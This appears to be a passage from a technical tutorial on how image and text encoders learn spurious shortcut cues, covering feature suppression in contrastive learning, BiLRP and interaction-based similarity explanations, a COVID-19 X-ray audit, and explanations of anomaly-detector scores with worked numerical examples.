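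The training objective determines which cues are worth learning. SimCLR and similar methods reward features that appear in two random crops of the same image. Suppose each crop is half as wide and half as high as the image, and every position is equally likely. Every crop then contains the centre, but a point one tenth of the way in from the left and top edges falls inside a crop with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and inside both crops with probability 0.0016. Real recipes vary the crop size, but the tendency is the same, so a large central object is a better cue for matching crops than a small tag in the corner. Background colour and compression traces extend over the whole image, so they are always available.

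Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered scenes that each contained one of seven objects. After training with small crops as the only augmentation, the embeddings predicted background colour perfectly, but a classifier built on them identified the object only 14% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding colour distortion made background colour almost unpredictable from the embeddings and raised accuracy on the object to 100%.

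Even when two features both survive the alterations, the encoder may learn only one. Researchers call this feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, demonstrated it with images that contain two handwritten digits. One digit was always 20 pixels high, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained SimCLR on these images and then tested how well a linear probe could recognise the small digit on its own:

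| Height of the other digit | SimCLR, accuracy on the small digit | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.0% |

A network with random weights scored about 16.5%, so by the end SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit. Lowering the temperature τ in the loss from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the last score to 39.9%, but the scores still declined.

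In another experiment, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra channels, which the alterations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder learning from the picture, partly because it could find nearly every matching pair from the number alone. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 images only about 1.6% share their number with another image. Larger batches contain more repeats, but each added bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the same share of repeats. The same bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by rebuilding its input and so still has to represent the picture.

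Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that better optimisation cannot rule out feature suppression. When the number of comparison images is very large, the contrastive loss has two parts. One is small when two views of an image get the same embedding, and the other is small when the embeddings of different images spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose that colour and shape vary independently, each is spread evenly, and the alterations used to create the views change neither. An encoder that outputs only colour then minimises both parts, as does one that outputs only shape, so the loss does not favour either encoder.

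Their experiments support this. They trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better and shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature, which puts more weight on the most similar pairs, favoured shape and texture at the expense of colour.

Robinson and colleagues also proved that if all the images the encoder has to tell apart share a feature, the best encoder ignores that feature. By that logic, filling each batch with scans from a single hospital would give the encoder no reason to encode the hospital's lettering. But if the hospital's patients also tend to have the same disease, the encoder would have less reason to encode the disease too. Their remedy changes the embeddings during training, making matching pairs less alike and non-matching pairs more alike along the directions the encoder already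 uses. This pushes the encoder to find additional features. In their tests, it reduced feature suppression without this trade-off between features.

A model trained to match images with captions can use anything that identifies the caption, such as printed words. Faces should also help when captions name the people shown, but Lin and colleagues audited only text. An auditor could check this by running the same steps with a face detector. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) extends the idea of suppression to image-text training and links it to the finding that CLIP gives high similarity to some images with quite different content. Adding a reconstruction task to the objective can help, but it requires too much computation at CLIP's scale.

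### Is the data or the learner to blame?

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues broke a classifier's response to each ImageNet class into components and had a person mark those that showed something other than the object, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person checked the results, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes. The team then collected photographs that contain only the spurious feature, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and found that four classifiers of different designs all labelled the feeder "hummingbird". They concluded that the training set was the main problem.

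Their evidence is also consistent with the model itself affecting how much it relies on a shortcut. They built a test set from such photographs and kept a picture only if at least two of the four classifiers made the mistake, so the selection guarantees some agreement between classifiers. The models also differed in how well they separated real pictures of a class from pictures with only the cue. Two networks trained on the same 1,000-class data scored 0.803 and 0.882, where 1 is perfect.

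Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, studied 194 public image-text models. In their hardest test, models must identify the type of a car when the background and a nearby object may both point to the wrong answer. Models trained on a curated corpus of about 2 billion pairs had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered corpus of similar size. The whole gap can't be attributed to curation, as Sarridis and colleagues do, because the averages cover different models and the curated corpus had also gone through a further enhancement step. But models trained on curated corpora also tended to do better in comparisons that held fixed the model family, image resolution and patch size (the size of the pieces into which the model cuts an image). Model design also affected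 the results, since increasing only the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.8 points.

The best evidence that the training method matters comes from experiments that keep the images fixed. Chen and colleagues' small digit was easy to learn with labels but nearly impossible to learn with SimCLR, and Robinson and colleagues changed which features an encoder learned by adjusting the temperature. The best evidence that the data matters comes from experiments that keep the training method fixed, such as the retraining on LAION subsets and the three sets with different camera correlations. None of these experiments varied both factors over a wide range, so we can't tell which matters more in a typical encoder.

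A more useful question for an audit is what kind of link a cue needs before the encoder will learn it. An encoder trained on labels or captions benefits from cues that correlate with particular classes or topics, which measures such as Cramér's V can find in the corpus. In Stojnić and colleagues' compression experiment, a network trained with no link between settings and class could barely tell the settings apart. An encoder trained to match views of the same image can learn a cue without any such link. Chen and colleagues' random numbers were unrelated to the pictures' content, yet the encoder learned them at the expense of that content. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this is why DINO encoders, which learn without labels or captions, are less sensitive to camera and compression traces but not free of them.

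An auditor of an image-only encoder should therefore also use the list of alterations to identify features that survive in both views and differ between images. Scanner noise, film borders and a hospital's typeface could all qualify, even if every hospital sees the same mix of patients.

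## Explaining why an encoder calls two inputs similar

Checks on the training data and objective give an auditor a list of cues that an encoder might have learned. To find out which ones it relies on, the auditor can take two inputs that the encoder places close together and trace their similarity score back to the features that produced it. The usual heatmap explains a classifier's score for one input, so it has to be adapted to a similarity score, which depends on two.

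### What a single heatmap leaves out

An auditor could hold the second input's embedding fixed. The similarity then becomes a weighted sum of the numbers in the first embedding, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can divide it among the first input's pixels to produce a heatmap. Swapping the roles gives a heatmap for the second input. Neither heatmap shows which parts of the two inputs the encoder matched with each other.

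Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, its caption mentions both, and two encoders each give the pair a similarity score of 6. In the first encoder, matching the cat's region with the word "cat" contributes 3 points, and matching the dog's region with "dog" contributes 3. In the second, the cat's region is matched with "dog" and the dog's region with "cat", and each match again contributes 3 points. Both encoders produce the same heatmaps, with 3 points on each animal and 3 on each word.

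*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) tested how well explanations link words to the right parts of an image. The researchers joined four ImageNet pictures into one, wrote a prompt naming one to four of the objects, and measured the share of each explanation that linked words to the right pictures. Chance was 0.25. A leading heatmap method for CLIP scored 0.68 with one object and only 0.28 with four. A method that gives a value to each pair of word and image patch scored 0.83 with one object and 0.85 with four.

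Explanations of this kind are called second-order attributions. For example, suppose two X-rays each have printed text of strength 1 and a lung feature of strength 0.5. A small linear encoder maps each X-ray to the embedding (2 × text + lung, lung), which is (2.5, 0.5) for both. The dot product of the two embeddings is 2.5² + 0.5² = 6.5.

Each 2.5 is 2 from the text plus 0.5 from the lung, so multiplying the two 2.5s gives 4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25. The second number adds another 0.25 from the lung alone.

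| | Text in X-ray B | Lung in X-ray B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in X-ray A | 4 | 1 |
| Lung in X-ray A | 1 | 0.5 |

The four entries add up to 6.5, and text matched with text accounts for 62% of that. A heatmap of X-ray A would show the row totals, 5 for the text and 1.5 for the lung. Of the lung's 1.5, 1.0 comes from matching A's lung with B's text, because the encoder's first number responds to both lung and text.

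### BiLRP: passing the score back through the layers

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this decomposition to deep networks. For a linear encoder with weight table W, the contribution of feature i in one input and feature i′ in the other is

⟨column i of W, column i′ of W⟩ × xᵢ × x′ᵢ′

A deep network has no single table W. One substitute is the second derivative of the similarity with respect to the two features, multiplied by both feature values. Eberle and colleagues call this Hessian × Product. It is exact for networks whose output doubles when the input doubles, including common designs without bias terms (constants added inside a layer). But derivatives in deep networks are noisy, so the explanations are noisy too.

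Their alternative, BiLRP, works backwards one layer at a time, as LRP does, but passes relevance between pairs of units. At the top, each embedding number is paired with itself and gets relevance φₖ(x) × φₖ(x′), its term in the dot product. Pairs of different embedding numbers get zero. The relevance of a pair (j, j′) in the layer below is then

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ [ zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ / Σⱼⱼ′ zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ ] × Rₖₖ′

where zⱼₖ is what unit j contributes to unit k above it. A pair of lower units thus gets a share of the upper pair's relevance in proportion to the product of their contributions.

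In the X-ray example, the first number in both images' embeddings is 2.5, of which text contributes 2 and the lung 0.5. Its relevance is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The text-text pair therefore gets (2 × 2)/6.25 of this relevance, or 4, and the text-lung pair gets (2 × 0.5)/6.25 of it, or 1. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

Applied directly, the rule would need a table of all pairs of units at every layer, which is impossibly large for a real network. The fraction, however, separates into one factor for each image. An auditor can therefore run ordinary LRP on each image separately, once per embedding number, and combine the results at the end:

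BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. For the toy encoder, LRP gives (2, 0.5) for the first embedding number and (0, 0.5) for the second. The outer product of (2, 0.5) with itself has entries 4, 1, 1 and 0.25. The outer product of (0, 0.5) with itself has 0.25 for lung with lung and zeros elsewhere. Adding the two gives the same table as before.

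For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 embedding dimensions, this takes 4,096 backward passes per pair of images. On another network, Eberle and colleagues needed only 200 passes because they randomly projected its output onto 100 dimensions. The heatmaps for an image do not depend on which image it is paired with, so an auditor who stores them can explain every pair among 100 images with 100 sets of passes. Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so the usual display sums their values over pairs of patches and draws lines between the patches with the largest totals.

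BiLRP also has a parameter, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. At γ = 0, the method reduces to Hessian × Product. Eberle and colleagues tested γ on a task with a known answer. They trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so a correct explanation links only the matching digits. Hessian × Product came fairly close but added spurious negative links. Setting γ to 0.09 removed most of them, and higher values gave worse explanations. The correct links aren't known for a real encoder, so choosing γ is partly a matter of judgement.

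### Integrated Jacobians: comparing with a blank input

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, handle an image and a caption, which pass through different encoders. Their method needs a blank reference for each, a black image and a caption made of padding. It starts from four similarity scores:

s(image, caption) − s(blank, caption) − s(image, blank) + s(blank, blank)

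Subtracting the middle two scores removes what the image and the caption would each score alone, and adding the last corrects for subtracting the blank score twice. The result depends on the image and caption together.

To divide that remainder among pairs of features, the method moves from the blank to the real input in small steps, 50 in their experiments. At each step it computes the Jacobian, the table of how fast each embedding number changes with each input feature, and then it averages the tables. The value for a pair of image feature i and caption feature j is

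Aᵢⱼ = (image − blank)ᵢ × [ Σₖ Jₖᵢ(image) × Jₖⱼ(caption) ] × (caption − blank)ⱼ

For the toy linear encoder, with a blank input of zero, the Jacobian equals the weight matrix at every step, and the result is identical to BiLRP's.

The pair values add up to the four-score expression, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. They add up to the similarity itself only if all three scores involving blanks are close to zero. Suppose an image and caption score 0.30, the blank image scores 0.10 with the caption, the blank caption scores 0.12 with the image, and the two blanks score 0.08 with each other. The pair values then add up to 0.16, leaving 0.14 of the similarity unexplained.

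Moeller and colleagues attribute the similarity score to a late layer of each encoder because attributing it to the pixels takes a great deal of computation. A transformer repeatedly mixes information between patches, so by that layer it may have moved content from one patch to another. A bright patch in the corner of the attribution map is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the encoder relied on the corner of the photograph.

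The method was tested on photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. For OpenAI's CLIP, the patch with the highest value for an object's name fell inside the right box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. The score was 63.3% for a CLIP model trained on LAION and rose to 83.2% after further training on photographs from the same collection as the test. The attribution method didn't change, so at least some of the patches outside the boxes reflect what the encoder had learned.

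The misses are useful for an audit. In about half of the roughly 200 worst cases for each of three models, the scene's contents usually appear together, as in a bathroom or a baseball court. The encoder may have linked an object's name to its usual surroundings, which is how a background becomes a spurious cue.

### Interaction indices: hiding parts of both inputs

A different family of methods treats the encoder as a black box and hides parts of the inputs. Let ν(M) be the similarity when only the patches and words in the set M are visible. With everything else hidden, the interaction between a patch and a word is

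ν(both) − ν(patch only) − ν(word only) + ν(neither)

If these scores are 0.30, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.15, the interaction is 0.07. Integrated Jacobians start from a calculation of the same form, but for the whole image and caption instead of one patch and one word.

The interaction can change with whatever else is visible, so an index averages it over many sets of visible parts. Shapley and Banzhaf indices, which come from game theory, differ in how they weight those sets. The Banzhaf index weights every set equally. With 196 patches and 30 words, that means that nearly every set hides close to half of the input, and the encoder is mostly judging images unlike any it was trained on. Baniecki and colleagues therefore use a weighted version in which each part is visible with a probability p chosen by the user. Their method, FIxLIP, finds the values that best predict the similarity of the masked inputs:

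ν(M) ≈ constant + values of the visible parts + values of the visible pairs

In tests, p = 0.7 worked better when up to half of the input was removed, and p = 0.3 when more was removed. No single setting is correct, because the two explain the encoder's behaviour on different inputs.

Estimating an effect for every pair is difficult because 226 patches and words form 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP can first keep only the parts with the largest individual effects. Keeping 72, for example, leaves 2,556 pairs, but this could remove a cue that matters only in combination with something else. FIxLIP also saves computation because CLIP processes images and captions separately. Encoding 2,048 masked images and 1,024 masked captions takes 3,072 runs but gives about 2.1 million similarity scores, the number Baniecki and colleagues used per image-caption pair.

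One of their examples involves printed text, which CLIP is known to read. The strongest link was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch showing the word "dollar". The image and the caption did belong together, but this link is a poor reason to match them.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of model calls by fitting decision trees to the masked scores and calculating the trees' interactions exactly. Because the trees only approximate the encoder, a further step estimates the interactions in the trees' errors. That step becomes unreliable as the number of input parts grows, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30. An explanation of a full image and caption may therefore describe the trees more faithfully than it describes CLIP. Even so, the method outperformed two earlier estimators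 on CLIP explanations.

### Cost, completeness and accuracy

The methods differ most in what they require and in whether their values sum to the similarity, a property called completeness. In the table, D is the number of dimensions in an embedding.

| | BiLRP | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Every layer, with a suitable rule for each type | Gradients, and a blank reference input | Similarity scores for masked inputs |
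| Work per pair of inputs | 2 × D backward passes | 2 × D backward passes for each of about 50 steps | About 2 million scores, from far fewer encoder runs |
| Do the pair values add up to the similarity? | Yes, if the network has no bias terms | Approximately, if the blanks score near zero | Not by themselves; the fit also has a constant and values for single parts |

Completeness is a useful but weak test. In the X-ray example, an explanation that wrongly assigned all 6.5 points to text matched with text would still pass it.

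Faithfulness tests check whether the explanation predicts what the encoder does. In a deletion test, the tester removes parts of the input, starting with those the explanation gives the highest values, and the method scores better if similarity falls faster. Moeller and colleagues reported that their method was better than four alternatives at choosing which image patches to remove. Baniecki and colleagues found that the same method did poorly on deletion in their own comparison. They think this is because it gives values only to pairs of one patch and one word, and leaves out single parts and pairs within the image or within the caption.

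The ranking reversed on the test with four joined pictures. Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.92 with four objects, and the versions of FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86. An auditor who wants to know which word goes with which region could reasonably prefer Moeller and colleagues' method, while FIxLIP is better for predicting how the similarity score will change when something is hidden. Some of FIxLIP's advantage on the masking tests is built in, because it chooses its values to predict the scores of masked inputs.

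*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no method of this kind is guaranteed to be faithful, and recommends treating the results of different methods as separate pieces of evidence. That seems right for audits too. If BiLRP and a masking method both attribute the similarity to the lettering, the finding does not depend on a particular propagation rule or choice of mask.

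### Text encoders

The same methods work for encoders that compare sentences, with pairs of words instead of pairs of patches. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) adapts BiLRP to transformers. Attention and layer normalisation break the rule that relevance is preserved from layer to layer, so Vasileiou and Eberle treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass. This leaves the encoder's outputs unchanged, but some relevance is still lost because of bias terms.

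In one test, a model was trained to count the nouns that two sentences share, and explanations of its output were compared with the known links between words. The average agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for comparing the embeddings of individual words. Comparing embeddings linked identical words of every kind, although the model counted only nouns, so a table of word similarities can be misleading as an explanation.

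### The COVID-19 X-rays

The best-documented use of BiLRP in an audit is Kauffmann and colleagues' study of PubMedCLIP, the CLIP model fine-tuned on radiology images. They imitated the early months of the pandemic, when COVID-19 scans were scarce and researchers pooled whatever they could find. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative and taken at a single hospital between 1992 and 2015, with a public GitHub collection of 342 positive and 193 negative scans from many places.

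After splitting the patients into training and test groups, they trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings. The training set had 272 positive scans and 2,720 negative ones, and 94% of the negatives came from NIH. The test set had 70 positives and 70 negatives, of which 45 came from NIH and 25 from GitHub. Performance in the 2024 preprint was as follows, with balanced accuracy meaning the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives:

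| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |

The classifier got every NIH scan right, so all of the false positives were GitHub scans. The 40% rate is 10 of 25 negatives, so each scan moves it by 4 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%, and would be wider if several of the scans came from the same patient. The difference between the sources is much more certain than the rate. If the 10 errors were spread at random among the 70 negatives, all of them would land on GitHub scans less than once in 100,000 tries.

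The overall score also depends heavily on the mix of sources. If the test negatives had come from NIH and GitHub in the same proportions as the training negatives, the same error rates would have given a false positive rate of about 2.5% and a balanced accuracy above 94%. A random split of the combined data would have made the problem even harder to detect.

Kauffmann and colleagues then applied BiLRP to pairs of scans. When both scans were COVID-positive, the strongest links were between the annotations printed on the two films, not between the lungs. The annotations varied in type and position among the GitHub scans but were much more uniform among the NIH scans. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the scans also clustered more by source than by diagnosis.

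A short formula connects the similarity to the classifier. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, and its score for a new scan x can be written as

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ × similarity(x, xᵢ) + constant

where the xᵢ are training scans, and αᵢ is positive for COVID-positive scans and negative for the others. A match between annotations therefore raises or lowers the score directly. If the same lettering had been equally common on positive and negative training scans, its contributions would have roughly cancelled. But the positives all came from GitHub and nearly all the negatives from NIH.

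LRP heatmaps of the classifier were consistent with this account. Annotations counted as evidence for COVID-19 on the positive scans, and annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against it on the negative scans. GitHub's negative scans lacked the NIH type of annotation, so they got little of this negative evidence and were often classified as positive.

The gap between the sources shows that something associated with the source misled the classifier, and the explanations suggest that lettering is the most likely cause. But the GitHub negatives come from many hospitals and machines, so they may also be harder for other reasons. The preprint reports no test in which the researchers painted out the annotations and scored the scans again. Only a planted-cue test could show how many of the 10 errors the lettering caused.

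### Trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues also looked for Clever Hans effects in general-purpose encoders, using ImageNet pictures of trucks and fish. For two pictures of garbage trucks, their explanations showed that CLIP relied on a logo with lettering in the lower left corner of both, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. This difference is consistent with the encoders' training objectives.

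As a check, the researchers pasted the logo onto every truck picture and mapped the embeddings of the original and altered pictures together. The two sets formed separate clusters for CLIP but not for SimCLR, Barlow Twins or an encoder trained with labels. This separation and the drop in truck accuracy mentioned earlier both support the BiLRP result without depending on an attribution method.

All three encoders trained without class labels did badly on the fish. In pairs of pictures of coho salmon held by anglers, CLIP matched the anglers' faces, SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched their bodies, and none responded much to the fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins probably rely on bodies because cropping favours large central objects.

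The corresponding map of embeddings is less helpful. Every encoder placed pictures containing people close together, but people are also concentrated in six of the 16 fish classes, so an encoder that grouped the pictures by species would have produced some of the same pattern. The encoder trained with labels did focus on the fish, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the others because its training labels were the ImageNet classes themselves. It had a different flaw, matching parts such as the wheels of one truck with the roof of another because both trucks were in the same class.

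### Choosing pairs and combining explanations

These examples show that the encoders can match pictures for bad reasons, but a few selected pairs can't show how often they do. If lettering dominates only 2% of the pairs in a collection, an auditor who checks 500 pairs will still find about 10 examples, enough to fill a figure. Conversely, an auditor who happens to open five good pairs may wrongly conclude that the encoder is sound.

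Whether explaining one pair of inputs is enough evidence depends on the claim. Eberle and colleagues compared two scanned astronomical tables with identical content. A network designed to match digits did so, while a general image network matched different digits with each other and relied partly on the tables' borders. They concluded from this single pair that the first network was better for the task. One pair is a reasonable check that the first network's design works. Opitz and colleagues deliberately used a different example for each type of method, because a single example can't show that one method explains better than another.

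It makes sense to decide how to choose the pairs before looking at any explanations. Eberle and colleagues, for example, measured how stable a network's similarity was across neighbouring video frames, and found that the top layer scored best. They then explained the pairs of frames that contributed to that score. For a diver, the links ran between parts of the rotating body, as they should. For a footballer taking a corner kick, a good part of the score came from the corner flag, which doesn't move, and for a golfer it came from a small red object in the grass.

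An audit of an X-ray encoder could draw pairs at random from four groups:

- same diagnosis, same hospital
- same diagnosis, different hospitals
- different diagnoses, same hospital
- different diagnoses, different hospitals

Image pairs from one hospital that the encoder calls similar despite different diagnoses are especially useful, because a downstream classifier is likely to confuse them. Without diagnosis labels, the auditor can still sample at random from each image's nearest neighbours, and should include some less similar pairs for comparison.

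To combine many explanations, the auditor needs a number for each pair. A text detector can mark the lettering in both images, and the number can be the share of the similarity that comes from lettering matched with lettering. In the toy example that share is 62%, or 92% if it includes the entries that match text with lung, so the auditor needs to choose one definition beforehand. If lettering accounts for more than half of the similarity in 30 of 200 randomly chosen pairs, the estimated share of such pairs in the whole collection is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. The auditor should report positive and negative values separately, because they can cancel and make a strong cue look weak.

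Averaging heatmaps works only for a cue that stays in the same place. Kauffmann and colleagues' averages showed the NIH annotations clearly because they are always in the upper right corner, but lettering that moves from scan to scan would blur out. For text, Vasileiou and Eberle avoided this problem by grouping word pairs by part of speech across all 1,379 sentence pairs of a standard test set. In the weakest encoder they tested, noun-noun and noun-verb pairs contributed most to the similarity, but so did nouns paired with a separator marker that carries no meaning. An auditor can do the same for images by grouping patches into lettering, border, patient and background.

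Some cues will not appear in any of these displays. BiLRP drawings usually omit values close to zero, and compression or scanner noise contributes only a little at each point across the whole picture. Two scans may then seem to match at the lungs even though much of the score comes from thousands of tiny links that were not drawn. Adding up the omitted values shows how large that part is. If it is large, the auditor should test directly for the influence of compression or scanner noise by changing how the images were processed.

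## Explaining what drives an anomaly score

To explain a high anomaly score, an auditor has to find which normal examples affected the score and which pixels made the input differ from them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can do both with a backward pass much like the one that explains a similarity score.

### Two ways to measure distance

In their 2024 study of unsupervised models, Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares raw pixels. For a new image x and N normal training images, the score is

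o(x) = −(1/γ) log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ dⱼ) ]

Here dⱼ is the squared distance between x and training image j, the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. The formula is a soft minimum of these distances. When the constant γ is very large, the score is the distance to the nearest normal image, and when γ is close to zero, it is the average distance to all of them.

In the earlier example, a new item at (5, 5) had squared distances of 32 and 25 to the normal examples at (1, 1) and (2, 1). The soft minimum with γ = 0.1 gives it a score of 27.9, compared with 25 for the ordinary minimum.

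PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, compares features instead of pixels:

o(x) = maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − uⱼ‖

PatchCore uses a pretrained network to compute a feature vector φₖ(x) for each patch k of an image x. It compares these with a memory bank of vectors uⱼ computed from patches of normal images. For each patch, it finds the distance to the closest vector in the bank, and the largest of these distances is the anomaly score of the image. If an image has three patches at distances 0.3, 0.5 and 2.1, its score is 2.1. Small differences spread over the whole image therefore add up in D2Neighbors but not in PatchCore.

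### From the score to training images and pixels

LRP first divides the D2Neighbors score among the training images, giving most to the nearest:

Rⱼ = o(x) × exp(−γ dⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(−γ dᵢ)

In the example, the item at (2, 1) gets 67% of the score, or 18.6, and the item at (1, 1) gets 9.3. LRP then divides each of these amounts among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)² / dⱼ

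The new item differs from (1, 1) by 4 in both pixels, so the 9.3 splits evenly. It differs from (2, 1) by 3 and 4, so the 18.6 splits in the ratio 9 to 16. The first pixel gets 11.3 and the second 16.6, which again add up to 27.9.

A pixel heatmap shows where a difference lies, but not whether it consists of a broad stain or fine speckle. Kauffmann and colleagues separated the two with a "virtual layer". The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to changes between neighbouring pixels. Applying the transform and then its inverse returns the original image, so adding both steps in front of the detector leaves every score unchanged. LRP can then stop between the two steps and give each wave its share of the score:

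Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × (vₖ · (x − uⱼ))² / dⱼ

where vₖ is the pattern of wave k. With two pixels there are only two waves, one for change that both pixels share and one for the difference between them. The new item differs from the normal examples by similar amounts in both pixels, so the shared wave gets 27.5 of the 27.9. The method can also split the score by pixel and frequency together, which shows where in the picture the fine detail contributes.

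### Comparing heatmaps with marked defects

In their 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues explained three kinds of detector:

- A kernel density estimator, which scores an image by a soft minimum over pixel distances, much as D2Neighbors does.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The score is the squared difference between the image and the rebuilt version.
- A deep one-class model, which measures distance in the feature space of a network pretrained as a classifier.

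They tested the detectors on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, and on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 industrial products and materials. Both make it possible to mark the truly anomalous pixels. For each category they computed

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a random defective picture scores higher than a random sound one, so guessing gives 50%. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect, also as a percentage. On MVTec AD, these categories had the highest Clever Hans score for each detector:

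| Detector | Category | Detection accuracy | Clever Hans score | Implied explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |

For a piece of wood with small holes, the kernel density estimator's heatmap mostly highlighted the grain. The autoencoder flagged a contaminated bottle because of fine details near the rim, although the contamination was large and in the middle. For an open zipper, the deep model relied mostly on the edge between the fabric and the white background.

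Kauffmann and colleagues traced these errors more to the design of the detectors than to the data. Distances between images with many pixels all become similar, and the kernel density estimator then almost measures the distance to the average normal image. Ordinary variation, such as wood grain, adds to that distance. The autoencoder may reconstruct a large stain more easily than a harmless fine pattern. The deep model's network was trained for classification and learned to ignore some kinds of variation, which may include defects.

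The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and a heatmap puts equal weight on only 4 of them and none elsewhere. The cosine similarity is 4/√(4 × 100) = 0.2, so a detector with perfect accuracy would get a Clever Hans score of 80, even though it relied only on the defect. One of the study's MNIST-C examples partly has this problem, because the deep model responded to the edges of an added stripe but not its interior. A detector's score can also improve because its accuracy falls.

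This second weakness affects the study's proposed remedy, which averages the three detectors' scores after putting them on a common scale. The combination had a lower average AUROC than the deep model alone but also a lower Clever Hans score, and Kauffmann and colleagues ranked it first on the two measures together. Its heatmaps did overlap the true defects more often. The comparison with the deep model is also uneven, because the researchers had tuned that model on a validation set containing some known anomalies.

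### What a change of resizing did

In their 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues tested whether reliance on irrelevant detail matters in use. They kept 5 of the 15 MVTec AD categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood) because D2Neighbors had F1 scores above 0.9 on them. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that are defective with the share of defective pictures that the detector flags, and 1 is perfect. This selection suits a study of right answers reached for the wrong reasons, but the results provide little evidence about the other ten categories.

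The explanations showed that D2Neighbors relied largely on the defects, which appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. But a considerable part of the score came from high frequencies, where the detector responded to printing on capsules, specks on pills and toothbrush bristles.

They then changed how the software shrank the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, but kept the detectors the same. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one pixel from each region and discards the rest. The replacement uses antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels to give a smoother picture. On average over the five categories, D2Neighbors' F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

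The remedy was to blur every image with an 11 × 11 Gaussian filter, during both training and use, so that the detector never received the finest detail.

| Detector | Original resizing | Antialiased resizing | Original, with blur | Antialiased, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors with absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors with fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
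| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With the original resizing, the blur also raised F1 for three of the four detectors, most for PatchCore, and lowered it by 0.01 for D2Neighbors with absolute differences. Blurring could still be a bad choice for products with hairline cracks, because it might erase the cracks.

### Why better pictures made detection worse

Each resized image has 150,528 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Suppose a defect changes 500 of them by 0.8, and speckle makes any two images differ by about 0.05 everywhere. The defect adds 500 × 0.8² = 320 to the squared distance, and the speckle adds 150,528 × 0.05² ≈ 376. A defect-free image scores 376 and a defective one 696, so a threshold of 536 separates them.

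After the change, new pictures are smooth but the stored training pictures still have speckle. If antialiasing averages 16 pixels with independent speckle, the speckle's contribution to the score falls from 376 to about 200. Pictures without defects now score about 200 and defective ones about 520, both below the threshold, so the detector misses the defect even though it is as visible as before.

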